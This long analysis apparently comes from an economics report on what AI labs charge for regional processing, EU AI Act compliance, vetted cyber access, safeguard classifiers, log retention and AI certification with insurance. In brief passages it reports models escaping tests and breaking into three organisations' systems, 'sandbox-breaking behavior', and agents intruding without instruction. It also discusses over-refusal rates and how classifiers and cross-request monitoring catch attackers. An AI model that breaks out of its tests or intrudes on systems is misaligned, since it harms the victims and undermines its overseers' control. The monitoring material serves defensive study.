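Few of these items have a price of their own. An audit report costs a lab the same whether ten or ten thousand customers read it, and a lab that charged for it might lose sales to one that didn't. A promise to run the model in one country is an exception, because it limits which servers can do the work.

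Sellers charge extra to keep processing in a chosen region. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 10% surcharge on every kind of token when a customer restricts Claude to American servers, and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, has the same surcharge for processing in a chosen region. Google Cloud also adds 10% for its Gemini models. Raman and Hoder's *Announcing Priority Processing in Microsoft Foundry for Performance-Sensitive AI Workloads* (2026) describes a "modest additional 10% uplift" for keeping work within the US or the EU on Foundry, the service through which Microsoft rents out models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) covers Claude on other companies' clouds.

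| Service | Restriction | Surcharge over global price | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, direct from Anthropic | US only | 10% | Claude 4.6 and later |
| OpenAI's models, direct | One region | 10% | Models released since 5 March 2026 |
| OpenAI's models, FedRAMP service | Federal security rules | 10% | Models OpenAI offers there |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Any non-global service | 10% | Gemini 3 and later, since 1 July 2026 |
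| Microsoft Foundry, priority service | US or EU | 10% | Priority processing |
| Claude on AWS or Google Cloud | One region or group of regions | 10% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later |
| Claude on AWS GovCloud | AWS's US government cloud | 20% | Selected Claude models |

For Claude Opus 5, AWS's customers paid $5 per million input tokens for processing anywhere, $5.50 for a chosen region and $6 in GovCloud.

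These surcharges are the closest thing on any price list to a trust premium. Running a model in a particular region can add more to the price than specialising it for an industry. OpenAI charges the same for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for legal work as for the ordinary model, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A law firm that wants the ordinary model to run in a particular region pays 10% more, or $8.80 and $44.

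### One insurer's yearly bill

Say the insurer processes two million claims a year with Claude Opus 5.5. For each one, the model reads 25,000 tokens of forms, medical records and policy rules, and writes 5,000 tokens. At November's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the yearly bill is $400,000, split evenly between input and output.

| | Processing anywhere | Processing in the US only |
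|---|---|---|
| 50 billion input tokens | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| 10 billion output tokens | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $440,000 |
| Cost per claim | 20 cents | 22 cents |

The surcharge costs the insurer $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself if the promise saved the insurer's lawyers 100 hours a year at $400 an hour.

Other choices affect the bill more than the surcharge does. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, which would bring the US-only bill down to $220,000. It also charges 5% of the normal input price for Opus 5.5 to reread text it has recently processed and stored. If half of each claim's input were the same policy rules, and claims arrived steadily enough to keep the rules in storage, the insurer would save about $95,000 before the surcharge. The surcharge is also unlikely to make the insurer choose a different lab, since relative prices don't change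 when a rival adds the same 10%.

The $40,000 surcharge does not make Claude more accurate. If one claim in 1,000 went wrong and each mistake cost $200, halving the mistakes would save $200,000 a year, five times the surcharge.

A German insurer couldn't buy the equivalent promise from Anthropic directly. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers of its own service can choose only American or global processing and can store data only in the US. The insurer would have to go through a cloud company such as AWS or Google, and would still pay 10% more than the global price.

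### Cost, demand or both

Restricting where requests are processed raises the seller's costs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) explains that global routing can send a request to any supported region, which makes better use of the available computers. Suppose Europe needs 100 servers at its own busiest hour and 80 at America's, while America needs 100 at its own and 80 at Europe's. Two separate fleets would need 200 servers and one shared fleet would need 180, so separation takes about 11% more servers.

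That overstates the cost of a typical regional request. A token's price covers more than servers. If most customers accept processing anywhere, a seller can reserve its European servers for customers who insist on Europe and send everyone else's work to America. The restriction becomes expensive only when demand from customers who insist exceeds local capacity. A surcharge helps prevent that by discouraging customers who don't need regional processing from asking for it. Google Cloud advised customers of an earlier generation of Claude models to send most of their work to its global service and keep the regional ones for data that had to stay in a particular region.

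Google's price for fine-tuned models is better evidence of a real cost. A customer pays 1.5 times the base price to run its own tuned version of a Gemini model in one region, but only the base price on the global service. Other customers can't use a server while it is running one company's private version, so spare capacity is harder to fill.

Cost doesn't explain why the ordinary surcharge is 10% almost everywhere. Keeping work inside the US, which has many AI servers, ought to be cheaper than keeping it inside a small region. Anthropic adds 10% both to its cheapest current model, which costs 10 cents per million input tokens, and to one that costs $8. Four competitors charge the same round number, which looks more like a convention than a calculation.

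The timing suggests that demand also helps explain the surcharges. Google at first charged the same for Claude on its global and regional services, and started charging more for regional Gemini only in July 2026. Anthropic used to let organisations opt out of global routing, and has automatically moved those customers to its new US-only setting. For the same guarantee, they still pay standard prices on older models but 10% more on newer ones. Sellers may have noticed that regulated customers would pay extra. They may also have run short of computing capacity, since Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its supply, and a shortage makes it more expensive to limit which servers can be used.

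The surcharge probably has two causes. Providers incur a real cost, which justifies some charge, and customers whose lawyers insist on one region have little choice but to pay the going rate.

Metered use earned Anthropic about $26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If a tenth of that revenue had included the surcharge, the surcharge would have brought in roughly $240 million, before any share for the cloud companies. That is nearly half of what Gartner expects all companies to spend on AI application security in the whole year. But this revenue comes from controlling where computers run, so any company with servers in the right country can earn it.

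### Compliance bundled into a seat

Companies that buy AI by the seat often pay for compliance by choosing a more expensive plan. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes storage in a chosen region as part of ChatGPT Enterprise and its education plan, at no extra cost. Customers can choose from ten storage regions, and eligible customers can also have the model run in Europe, the US or the United Arab Emirates. The price of an Enterprise seat therefore includes residency, for which OpenAI charges software developers a 10% surcharge.

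Google seems to separate its plans more sharply. The *Gemini Enterprise Licensing White Paper*, from the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance, lists seats at $21 a month for small teams, $30 for larger organisations and $50 or more for the Plus edition, which includes data residency. A company with 1,000 employees would pay at least $240,000 a year more for Plus than for the $30 edition. Plus also has better governance and agent features, so the difference is a poor measure of what residency is worth, but it shows that a seller can earn far more than 10% extra by putting a legal requirement in its top plan.

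Labs also restrict which customers can use these features. Anthropic limits US-only processing in Claude Enterprise to customers on usage-based plans. In November 2025, OpenAI made regional processing available to developers whose organisations it had approved for advanced data controls. It handled their requests in the region and kept no copies.

Buyers may get less than the word "residency" suggests. OpenAI's promise covers running the model on a customer's content. User logins, request routing and storage of account details such as billing information may still happen outside the region. If an employee connects ChatGPT to another company's software, that company's terms apply to whatever ChatGPT sends it. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, isn't eligible. A compliance officer who wants every step to stay in Europe would need a stricter contract.

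### Demand created by the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also creates demand for documents about the model itself. Since August 2025, a company that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to record how it trained and tested the model and show these records to regulators on request. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most capable models have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the largest risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

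For sales, the developer's most important duty is to tell firms that build on its model what the model can and can't do, in enough detail for them to meet their own legal duties. A German bank, for example, might use Claude to decide who gets a loan. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the system's provider has to manage its risks, keep logs, let people oversee it and show that it is accurate. If the bank builds the system, it is the provider, and it can't describe the training of a model it didn't make. It needs the lab's documents, and a lab that prepares them well saves the bank work. Rival labs have the same legal duty, though, so none of them can easily charge for the basic documents.

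The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. Those for systems like the bank's, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A bank that was going to buy compliance software and legal advice in 2026 can now wait. The Act generally exempts systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterward, so the delay gives firms longer to launch systems without having to meet them. But a bank that expects to keep updating its system has a reason to choose a well-documented model now.

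The delay doesn't apply to the labs' duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from a lab, evaluate its models, and order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

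Labs can lower their legal risk by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Commission lets signatories show that they meet their duties by following the Code, and promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A lab that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. No outside body has to approve a model before the lab signs, so signing doesn't certify that the model is safe.

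Anthropic was already doing much of what the safety chapter requires. The chapter calls for a written framework for managing severe risks, and Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy two years earlier. A lab without such a policy would have to write one and follow it, so the Code reduces the cost advantage of doing less on safety.

### Mostly an entry requirement

Compliance does little to set Anthropic apart from its large rivals, most of which have also signed the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Code therefore gives a European buyer a reason to prefer Anthropic to Meta, but not to OpenAI or Google.

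Much the same is true of certificates. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, early for an AI lab but two months after AWS announced its own. Google and Microsoft also hold it for AI services. OpenAI tells European customers that its data protection follows SOC 2 Type 2 and CSA STAR, a public registry of cloud companies' security practices. It also offers the data processing contract that EU privacy law requires, and doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default. For US government work, OpenAI sells its own FedRAMP service, and agencies can use Claude through AWS GovCloud.

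Compliance paperwork can keep out small or new labs, which have to pay for audits and lawyers before they have many customers to spread the expense across. A customer with its own data centre can avoid some of the burden by running an open model there, since the data never leave its machines, but it then has to find its own security staff and auditors.

Anthropic has sometimes been behind on compliance. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Claude was available on Microsoft Foundry through data centres in Sweden, but that the processing could take place anywhere in the world. Anthropic also remained the operator. Gregor Beuster, an engineer, expected this to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise". He thought OpenAI's models were much easier to get approved because they are native to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft runs those models itself and can keep the processing within the EU. Anthropic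 has since added an option to keep Claude's processing on Foundry within the US for 10% more, but this doesn't help a German firm that needs its processing kept in the EU.

Beuster points out that German firms had already approved Microsoft, and that OpenAI's models benefited from that approval regardless of which model was safer. Claude benefits in the same way on AWS and Google Cloud. The advantage goes to the company that already has approval, usually the cloud company.

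### Approved models and safe models

A certified company can still run a model that does harm. Eighteen months after announcing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gone outside their tests and broken into three organisations' systems. The certificate wasn't necessarily wrong, because it covers whether a company has procedures for finding and correcting problems, and Anthropic did find and disclose these intrusions.

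Compliance can leave a customer with a worse model. OpenAI can promise processing inside the United Arab Emirates only for GPT-5.2, although it has since released several newer generations. Raman and Hoder likewise note that Microsoft's strictest regional option offers fewer models. If the newer models make fewer mistakes, a hospital that insists on local processing accepts more errors in exchange for knowing where its data is processed. Its lawyers may be right to insist, but the additional errors could harm patients.

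Buyers can also reject a model for reasons unrelated to its behavior. At the end of August 2026, AWS's government cloud offered Claude Opus 5 at 20% above the global price, on servers designed to meet federal security rules. Six months earlier, President Trump had announced a federal ban on Anthropic's technology during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic lost the government as a customer because of restrictions it had imposed for safety, and certification could not have reversed that.

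## Safeguards on the most capable models

In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release but offered it to about 50 organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale in June, relies on classifiers, separate AI models that act as guardrails. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for vetted customers. The classifiers made a public release possible but also led some paying customers to look for alternatives.

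### Applying for the unlocked version

A security team whose requests keep triggering the classifiers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme is open to paid plans and has had three levels of access since October. If Anthropic approves the application, it issues a grant. The customer then attaches the grant to chosen workspaces, which are separate areas within a company's account, according to *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. A bank can unlock the model for its security team and leave everyone else with the ordinary version.

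Customers who haven't applied can still look for flaws in their own source code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. The classifiers may interrupt them when they analyse malicious software or check whether a flaw is exploitable, but approved customers are interrupted much less. Some uses stay blocked for everyone. Cycode, a software security company, said when it announced that it had joined the programme that these include ransomware development and mass data theft. A separate programme for biologists, developed with the US government, relaxes the limits on life-science research and keeps the other safeguards in place.

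Anthropic has described the cyber programme as free, so an approved customer pays only for the tokens it uses. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks whether the customer has fixed what it found. These customers receive the model's findings but cannot prompt it freely.

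OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gained two tiers in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. One, Daybreak Blue, covers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The other adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer high-risk tasks, though SiliconANGLE reports that customers can't use it to look for weak points in live systems. In one of OpenAI's own tests of exploiting flaws, Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length. In another, GPT-5.6-Cyber was slightly ahead. Vetted customers may therefore be gaining mostly permission to do riskier work, rather than a more capable model.

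Accenture, IBM, Cisco and other partners use these models to protect their own clients, so OpenAI can earn from companies that never apply to it. In May, The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* noted that OpenAI hadn't published a price. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" level for hacking ability, to Daybreak customers before others. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but would initially limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

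### One model, one price

Anthropic has listed models at the same price more than once, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The table gives its prices per million input and output tokens since April.

| Release | Version on general sale | Restricted version | Who could get the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | None | Mythos Preview, over $20 and $100 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
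| June 2026 | Fable 5, $10 and $50 | Mythos 5, $10 and $50 | Project Glasswing partners |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, $10 and $50 | Mythos 5.1, no separate price announced | Vetted US organisations |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2, $8 and $40 | Mythos 5.2, from $8 and $40 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

The September pair shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, and Mythos scores 60.9%. The two are otherwise identical, so the five-point gap comes from tasks where the classifiers were triggered and a weaker model took over.

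Anthropic might have charged more for Fable if ordinary customers valued the safeguards, or more for Mythos if it were selling permission to use it. It priced the two equally in both June and November. Ordinary buyers can't choose between them, so the equal price is weak evidence of what those buyers would pay, but the company has passed up an obvious chance to charge for vetting. A security firm that finds flaws for a living would probably pay something for those extra five points.

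Vetted customers can also get Claude Opus 5.5 with relaxed safeguards, at half the token price of the more capable Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested both models on 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus, with its safeguards off, 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities.

The early Mythos Preview price looks more like a charge for scarcity, because it fell by more than half when Fable went on sale. But Anthropic's existing partners also got the cut, even though access to Mythos was still restricted. The simplest explanation is that a company can't easily charge $20 for a model when the public can buy nearly the same one for $10. Lower running costs may also have contributed.

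Direct sales of restricted models are probably small. If 200 organisations each spent $1 million a year on Mythos, Anthropic would take in $200 million, a little more than it earned on an average day in the third quarter. Fable matters far more. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Once it judged the classifiers good enough, it could sell Fable to everybody at twice the price of Opus. In that sense Fable's revenue can be credited to the classifiers, but only because Anthropic had promised not to sell the model without them. A lab without such a promise could have released the model in April and collected two more months of revenue.

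### Scarcity, fear and defence

Critics suspect other motives for the vetting. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares it to the identity checks that banks run on their customers, and can't tell whether Anthropic cares about safety or wants protection from lawsuits after a breach. Thompson reports that others see it as marketing, and both labs do have a product to offer people alarmed by their warnings. In August OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because of its hacking ability, and within days it was offering GPT-5.6-Cyber to defenders. Customers can also use the vetting to advertise themselves, as Cycode's announcement shows.

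The argument for giving defenders access first is that a bank can find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have an equally good tool. By Anthropic's count, early Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but that figure doesn't show how many were fixed. Firefox offers a better sign of progress, because Mozilla has scanned the browser with successive generations of Claude. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, says that "each round has left fewer, subtler bugs to find".

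Some of the help is free. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security, and Dataconomy (2026) reports $10 million in grants from OpenAI for vetted security organisations. Credits cost a lab much less than their face value and get people used to its tools. Still, volunteers who maintain widely used software could hardly afford scans at Mythos prices, and everyone who uses that software benefits from them.

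The scarcity charge doesn't fit the record well. A company that wanted to profit from scarcity would have kept the list short and the price high, but Anthropic quadrupled the list in two months, cut the price by more than half and then opened applications. The charge of selling fear is harder to dismiss, because accurate warnings would attract as many customers as exaggerated ones. Vetting also disadvantages the defenders it leaves out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were meeting high refusal rates at all the leading labs.

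### Requests blocked by mistake

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that it had set them stricter than ideal. Some customers may be blocked far more often than that average. If all the blocks fell on the one customer in 20 who works in security or biology, for example, those customers could be blocked in every session. At first, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Early tests by researchers, reported by longform.social, suggested that the cybersecurity blocks were broader than Anthropic's description implied.

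A fallback to Opus still costs the customer money, though less than a refusal would. A company whose work resembled Terminal-Bench would fail about 51 more tasks per 1,000 with Fable 5.1 than with Mythos 5.1, which would cost about $870 at the $17 that Rolfes assumed for a failed attempt. The seller loses more if the customer leaves. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among different labs' models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

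When it announced Fable 5.1, Anthropic said its newest biology safeguards intervene 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than the ones that launched with Fable 5. It also said Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The 85% figure measures a fall in mistakes, but the 60% figure comes partly from a rule change. Anthropic now lets Fable users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. If a team had 100 interventions a month and 30 of them were for searches for flaws in its own code, allowing those searches would remove 30 interventions without making the classifiers any better at telling attackers from defenders. Professional research in the life sciences still goes to the Opus models.

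With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60%. If the two reductions are comparable, about 16 of every 100 original interventions remain, but they may not be, since Anthropic measured the second across more of its products. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Customers who leave a lab because it blocks their requests may have the same problem elsewhere. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. A lab that makes fewer of these mistakes while catching as many attackers wins customers without reducing safety, so research on better classifiers is one of the few kinds of safety work with a clear commercial return. But a lab can also make fewer mistakes by letting more requests through, and customers can't tell which it has done.

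### Why Anthropic wanted the logs

Classifiers check requests one at a time, and some attacks can't be detected that way. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and the attacker sends only requests of a kind that is twice as common among attackers as among honest users. One such request raises the odds that the account is an attacker's to about 1 in 50,000, which is too low to justify blocking it. Twenty of them, if they are independent, multiply the original odds by 2^20, or about a million, which raises them to roughly ten to one. A lab that deletes each request after checking it can't combine this evidence, so its estimate never rises above 1 in 50,000.

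Stolen passwords and access keys raise the same difficulty, because requests made with a company's stolen key look ordinary until somebody compares them with the company's usual behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an operation against about 50 organisations used an AI agent that assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

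Anthropic required all prompts and answers for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be stored for 30 days, even when customers used the models through a cloud provider. It promised not to train on the data and to log each time an employee viewed it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated.

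Many regulated firms could not accept this, even those that understood the reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what a firm must do when a supplier starts holding its data: notify its own customers, amend contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules limit who may read privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's investigators are not among those permitted. For a law firm, storing even one prompt could be a breach of confidence, whatever the investigator did with it.

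Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models, and in August it announced a way to run safety checks without keeping their data.

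Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces public praise for the policy from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. By September, Stripe was also praising the system that replaced it. A customer with strict rules could keep using older models or, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains, allow storage in only one workspace. A bank might then use Fable on its public website's code and Opus 4.8 on client files. If Opus needed as many tokens, client-file work that would have earned Anthropic $1 million on Fable would earn it $500,000. The number of customers who did this isn't public, but Zvi lists the retention rule among the possible causes of the company's slower third quarter.

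### Logs in the customer's own cloud

On 1 September, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. The data are still kept for 30 days, but the customer can store them in its own account with Amazon or Google, holds the encryption keys and decides who has access.

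Anthropic's software, which the cloud company operates, occasionally scans the stored traffic in the background for about 15 minutes at a time, looking for patterns across requests. These include attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, leaked credentials, and agents that break into systems without being told to. If the software finds one, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, an alert that leaves out the prompts and answers. The customer's security team retrieves it and investigates. Anthropic gets an alert too, Metz reports, but can't open the data.

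Anthropic charges nothing for this, and the cloud company bills the customer for storage. The insurer that processes two million claims a year would generate about 60 billion tokens annually, or roughly 240 gigabytes of text, so 30 days' worth comes to 20 gigabytes. Even at ten cents a gigabyte, storage would cost $2 a month, compared with a yearly model bill of $400,000. The main expense is staff, because the customer is now responsible for the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes.

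The system shipped as a public beta on 23 November, for customers who use Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, AWS or Google Cloud. Microsoft Foundry will follow. Anthropic hasn't said how long a period each scan covers, and a patient attacker could spread requests over a longer one.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention. For almost three months, it went without the detection across those customers' sessions that it had called necessary in June, though classifiers still checked every request. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends the exception to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, for vetted security firms that already had zero retention. In April, firms with zero retention couldn't join the cyber programme, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Vetting makes the exception less risky, but it can't detect whether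 someone later steals a password.

The new arrangement works best where the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's key, the bank has every reason to act on the alert that night. If the bank's own agent is attacking someone else's network, the bank has less to lose than the network's owner, and it controls the evidence. Anthropic can press the customer or suspend its account, but it can't read that evidence. Under the June rule it could have, which mainly protected outsiders.

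### Switched off by order

The US government stopped sales of Fable 5 three days after they began. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government, citing national security powers, issued an export control directive on 12 June. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

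Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. A lab that sells tokens to a multinational doesn't ordinarily know each user's nationality, and any mistake would have violated the order. Anthropic does ask some users for a government ID and a selfie, but a company is unlikely to submit every programmer's passport to use one model. Fable returned on 1 July.

The interruption probably cost Anthropic little in immediate sales, because customers could use other Claude models for much of the work. If Fable would have supplied a tenth of Anthropic's revenue during those 18 days, and every customer had moved to Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic would have lost about $115 million, or 1% of the quarter's revenue. But foreign customers who had moved important tasks to Fable that week learned that the US government could cut off access to it overnight.

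The safeguards didn't prevent any of this. The directive covered Fable, with its classifiers, as well as Mythos. After the government approved, Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to US organisations, and the company was working with the government on which foreign partners it could add.

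## Independent certification and insurance

Vetted access still depends on the lab's own account of its model. An independent tester could check, for example, whether safeguards that block fewer legitimate requests still stop as many attackers. A certificate based on such tests might be worth money, because buyers would approve the product faster or an insurer would charge them less.

### From a test to a premium

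The process starts with a standard, a written list of what a product must and must not do. A tester tries the product against the list, and a certifier vouches for the result. An insurer can then use the result to estimate how often the product will cause a claim. A simple formula for the yearly premium is

premium = p × L × (1 + λ)

where p is the chance of a claim in a year and L is its size. The loading, λ, covers the insurer's expenses, its profit and the possibility that it has got p wrong.

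Suppose a company lets an AI agent deal with its customers and wants insurance against a $5 million lawsuit. The table uses invented numbers and a loading of 60%. In the last column, the insurer can't tell which model a company has and assumes an even chance of each.

| | Ordinary model | Safer model | Insurer can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
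| Loading | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Premium | $160,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |

A company may sensibly pay $160,000 to insure against an expected loss of $100,000, because a $5 million bill could ruin it. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* explains that this trade works when a loss hurts the policyholder more than the insurer, which spreads its losses over many policies.

If the insurer can tell the models apart, choosing the safer one saves the company $80,000 a year in premiums. That is more than the $50,000 reduction in expected loss, because the loading shrinks too. If the insurer can't, both kinds of customer pay $120,000, and an insured company saves nothing by choosing the safer model. Insurance that ignores the choice of model therefore weakens the case for paying extra for safety.

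A flat premium also drives away the safest customers, who are overcharged. As they leave, the average risk of the remaining customers rises and so does the premium, a process called adverse selection. There are signs of this in AI insurance. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers reported by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, companies that use generative AI heavily or have already had serious incidents with it tended to be keener on cover.

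Over 90% of those surveyed thought they needed insurance against AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a company that spends $500,000 a year on insurance, a 10% increase is $50,000, less than the price of the cheapest policy in the table. Respondents gave these answers without seeing a contract or committing any money.

### The argument for a certificate

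Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for certification in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July. They apply Akerlof's argument about lemons to AI companies, which can't charge more for careful work that buyers can't recognise. In their view, publishing more information doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a company that says little avoids this.

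They also complain that most tests examine a model before release, although its effects depend on who uses it, for what and under whose supervision. Existing schemes, they add, check whether a product avoids harm but not whether it does any good.

The paper rates ten schemes and finds that six, including the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for managing AI, give the market no usable signal. That seems too harsh on ISO/IEC 42001, since enterprise buyers do ask suppliers for the certificate. But the certificate shows only that a supplier passed, so buyers can't use it to rank suppliers that have it. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark aimed at consumers, gets a strong rating for market signals.

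Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw on three older systems for a better design:

- Health care grades evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials. An AI product could likewise qualify for a low tier on modest evidence and a higher one on stronger evidence.
- LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards four levels of certificate and doesn't require a perfect score on any one criterion.
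- SOC 2, the security report that American companies ask their suppliers for, spread because large buyers began to insist on it, without any law.

Tiered certification could help a developer charge more for being safer than the minimum. With four levels, the developer can advertise its higher level, but a bank that requires only the second has no reason to pay for the fourth. Evidence of benefit might sell better than evidence of safety, but buyers would then be paying for how well the product works rather than how safe it is.

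The SOC 2 history shows that a certificate can become compulsory in practice. It doesn't show whether certified suppliers sold more or charged more, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues give no figures for either. The effect would be hard to measure for any older certificate, including ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. For example, a software company might get certified because a large customer will sign only on that condition. Its sales could jump the following year even if no other customer cared about the certificate. A fair study would have to compare certified companies with similar ones that were about to be certified, and measure extra customers and higher prices separately.

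As evidence of demand for certification, the paper cites a 2026 ReframeVenture survey of 56 venture capital practitioners. Of those surveyed, 73% (about 41 people) expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had expertise in the subject and 14% (about eight people) rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The gap suggests that investors could use a certificate, but it doesn't show that they would pay more for a certified company.

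The paper argues for certification but does not test it. It concedes that certificates may change little if buyers keep choosing by price, convenience, speed or brand, so it proposes building them into procurement rules and insurance pricing.

### A certificate with a policy attached

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already does something similar. It launched in 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* puts the company's total funding at about €47 million.

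The AIUC-1 standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 requirements. For each one, a company needs a written policy, a technical measure and a working process, and outsiders attack the agent every quarter to test the measures. Lovable, whose agent writes software for people who mostly can't program, received the certificate in August 2026. Lovable's customers also get insurance through Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

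The voice-AI company ElevenLabs came first. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and mishaps modelled on real failures, and insurers used the results to offer a policy. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) earned the certificate for one of its agent platforms after more than 900 tests. The two companies may count tests differently, but the same certificate can evidently rest on very different amounts of testing.

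Stan thinks Lovable wanted to get past procurement departments. That can be worth a good deal even if the price stays the same. Suppose a start-up sells an agent for $600,000 a year, and a certificate shortens each customer's review from four months to two. The start-up starts collecting payments two months earlier, which is worth $100,000 per new customer.

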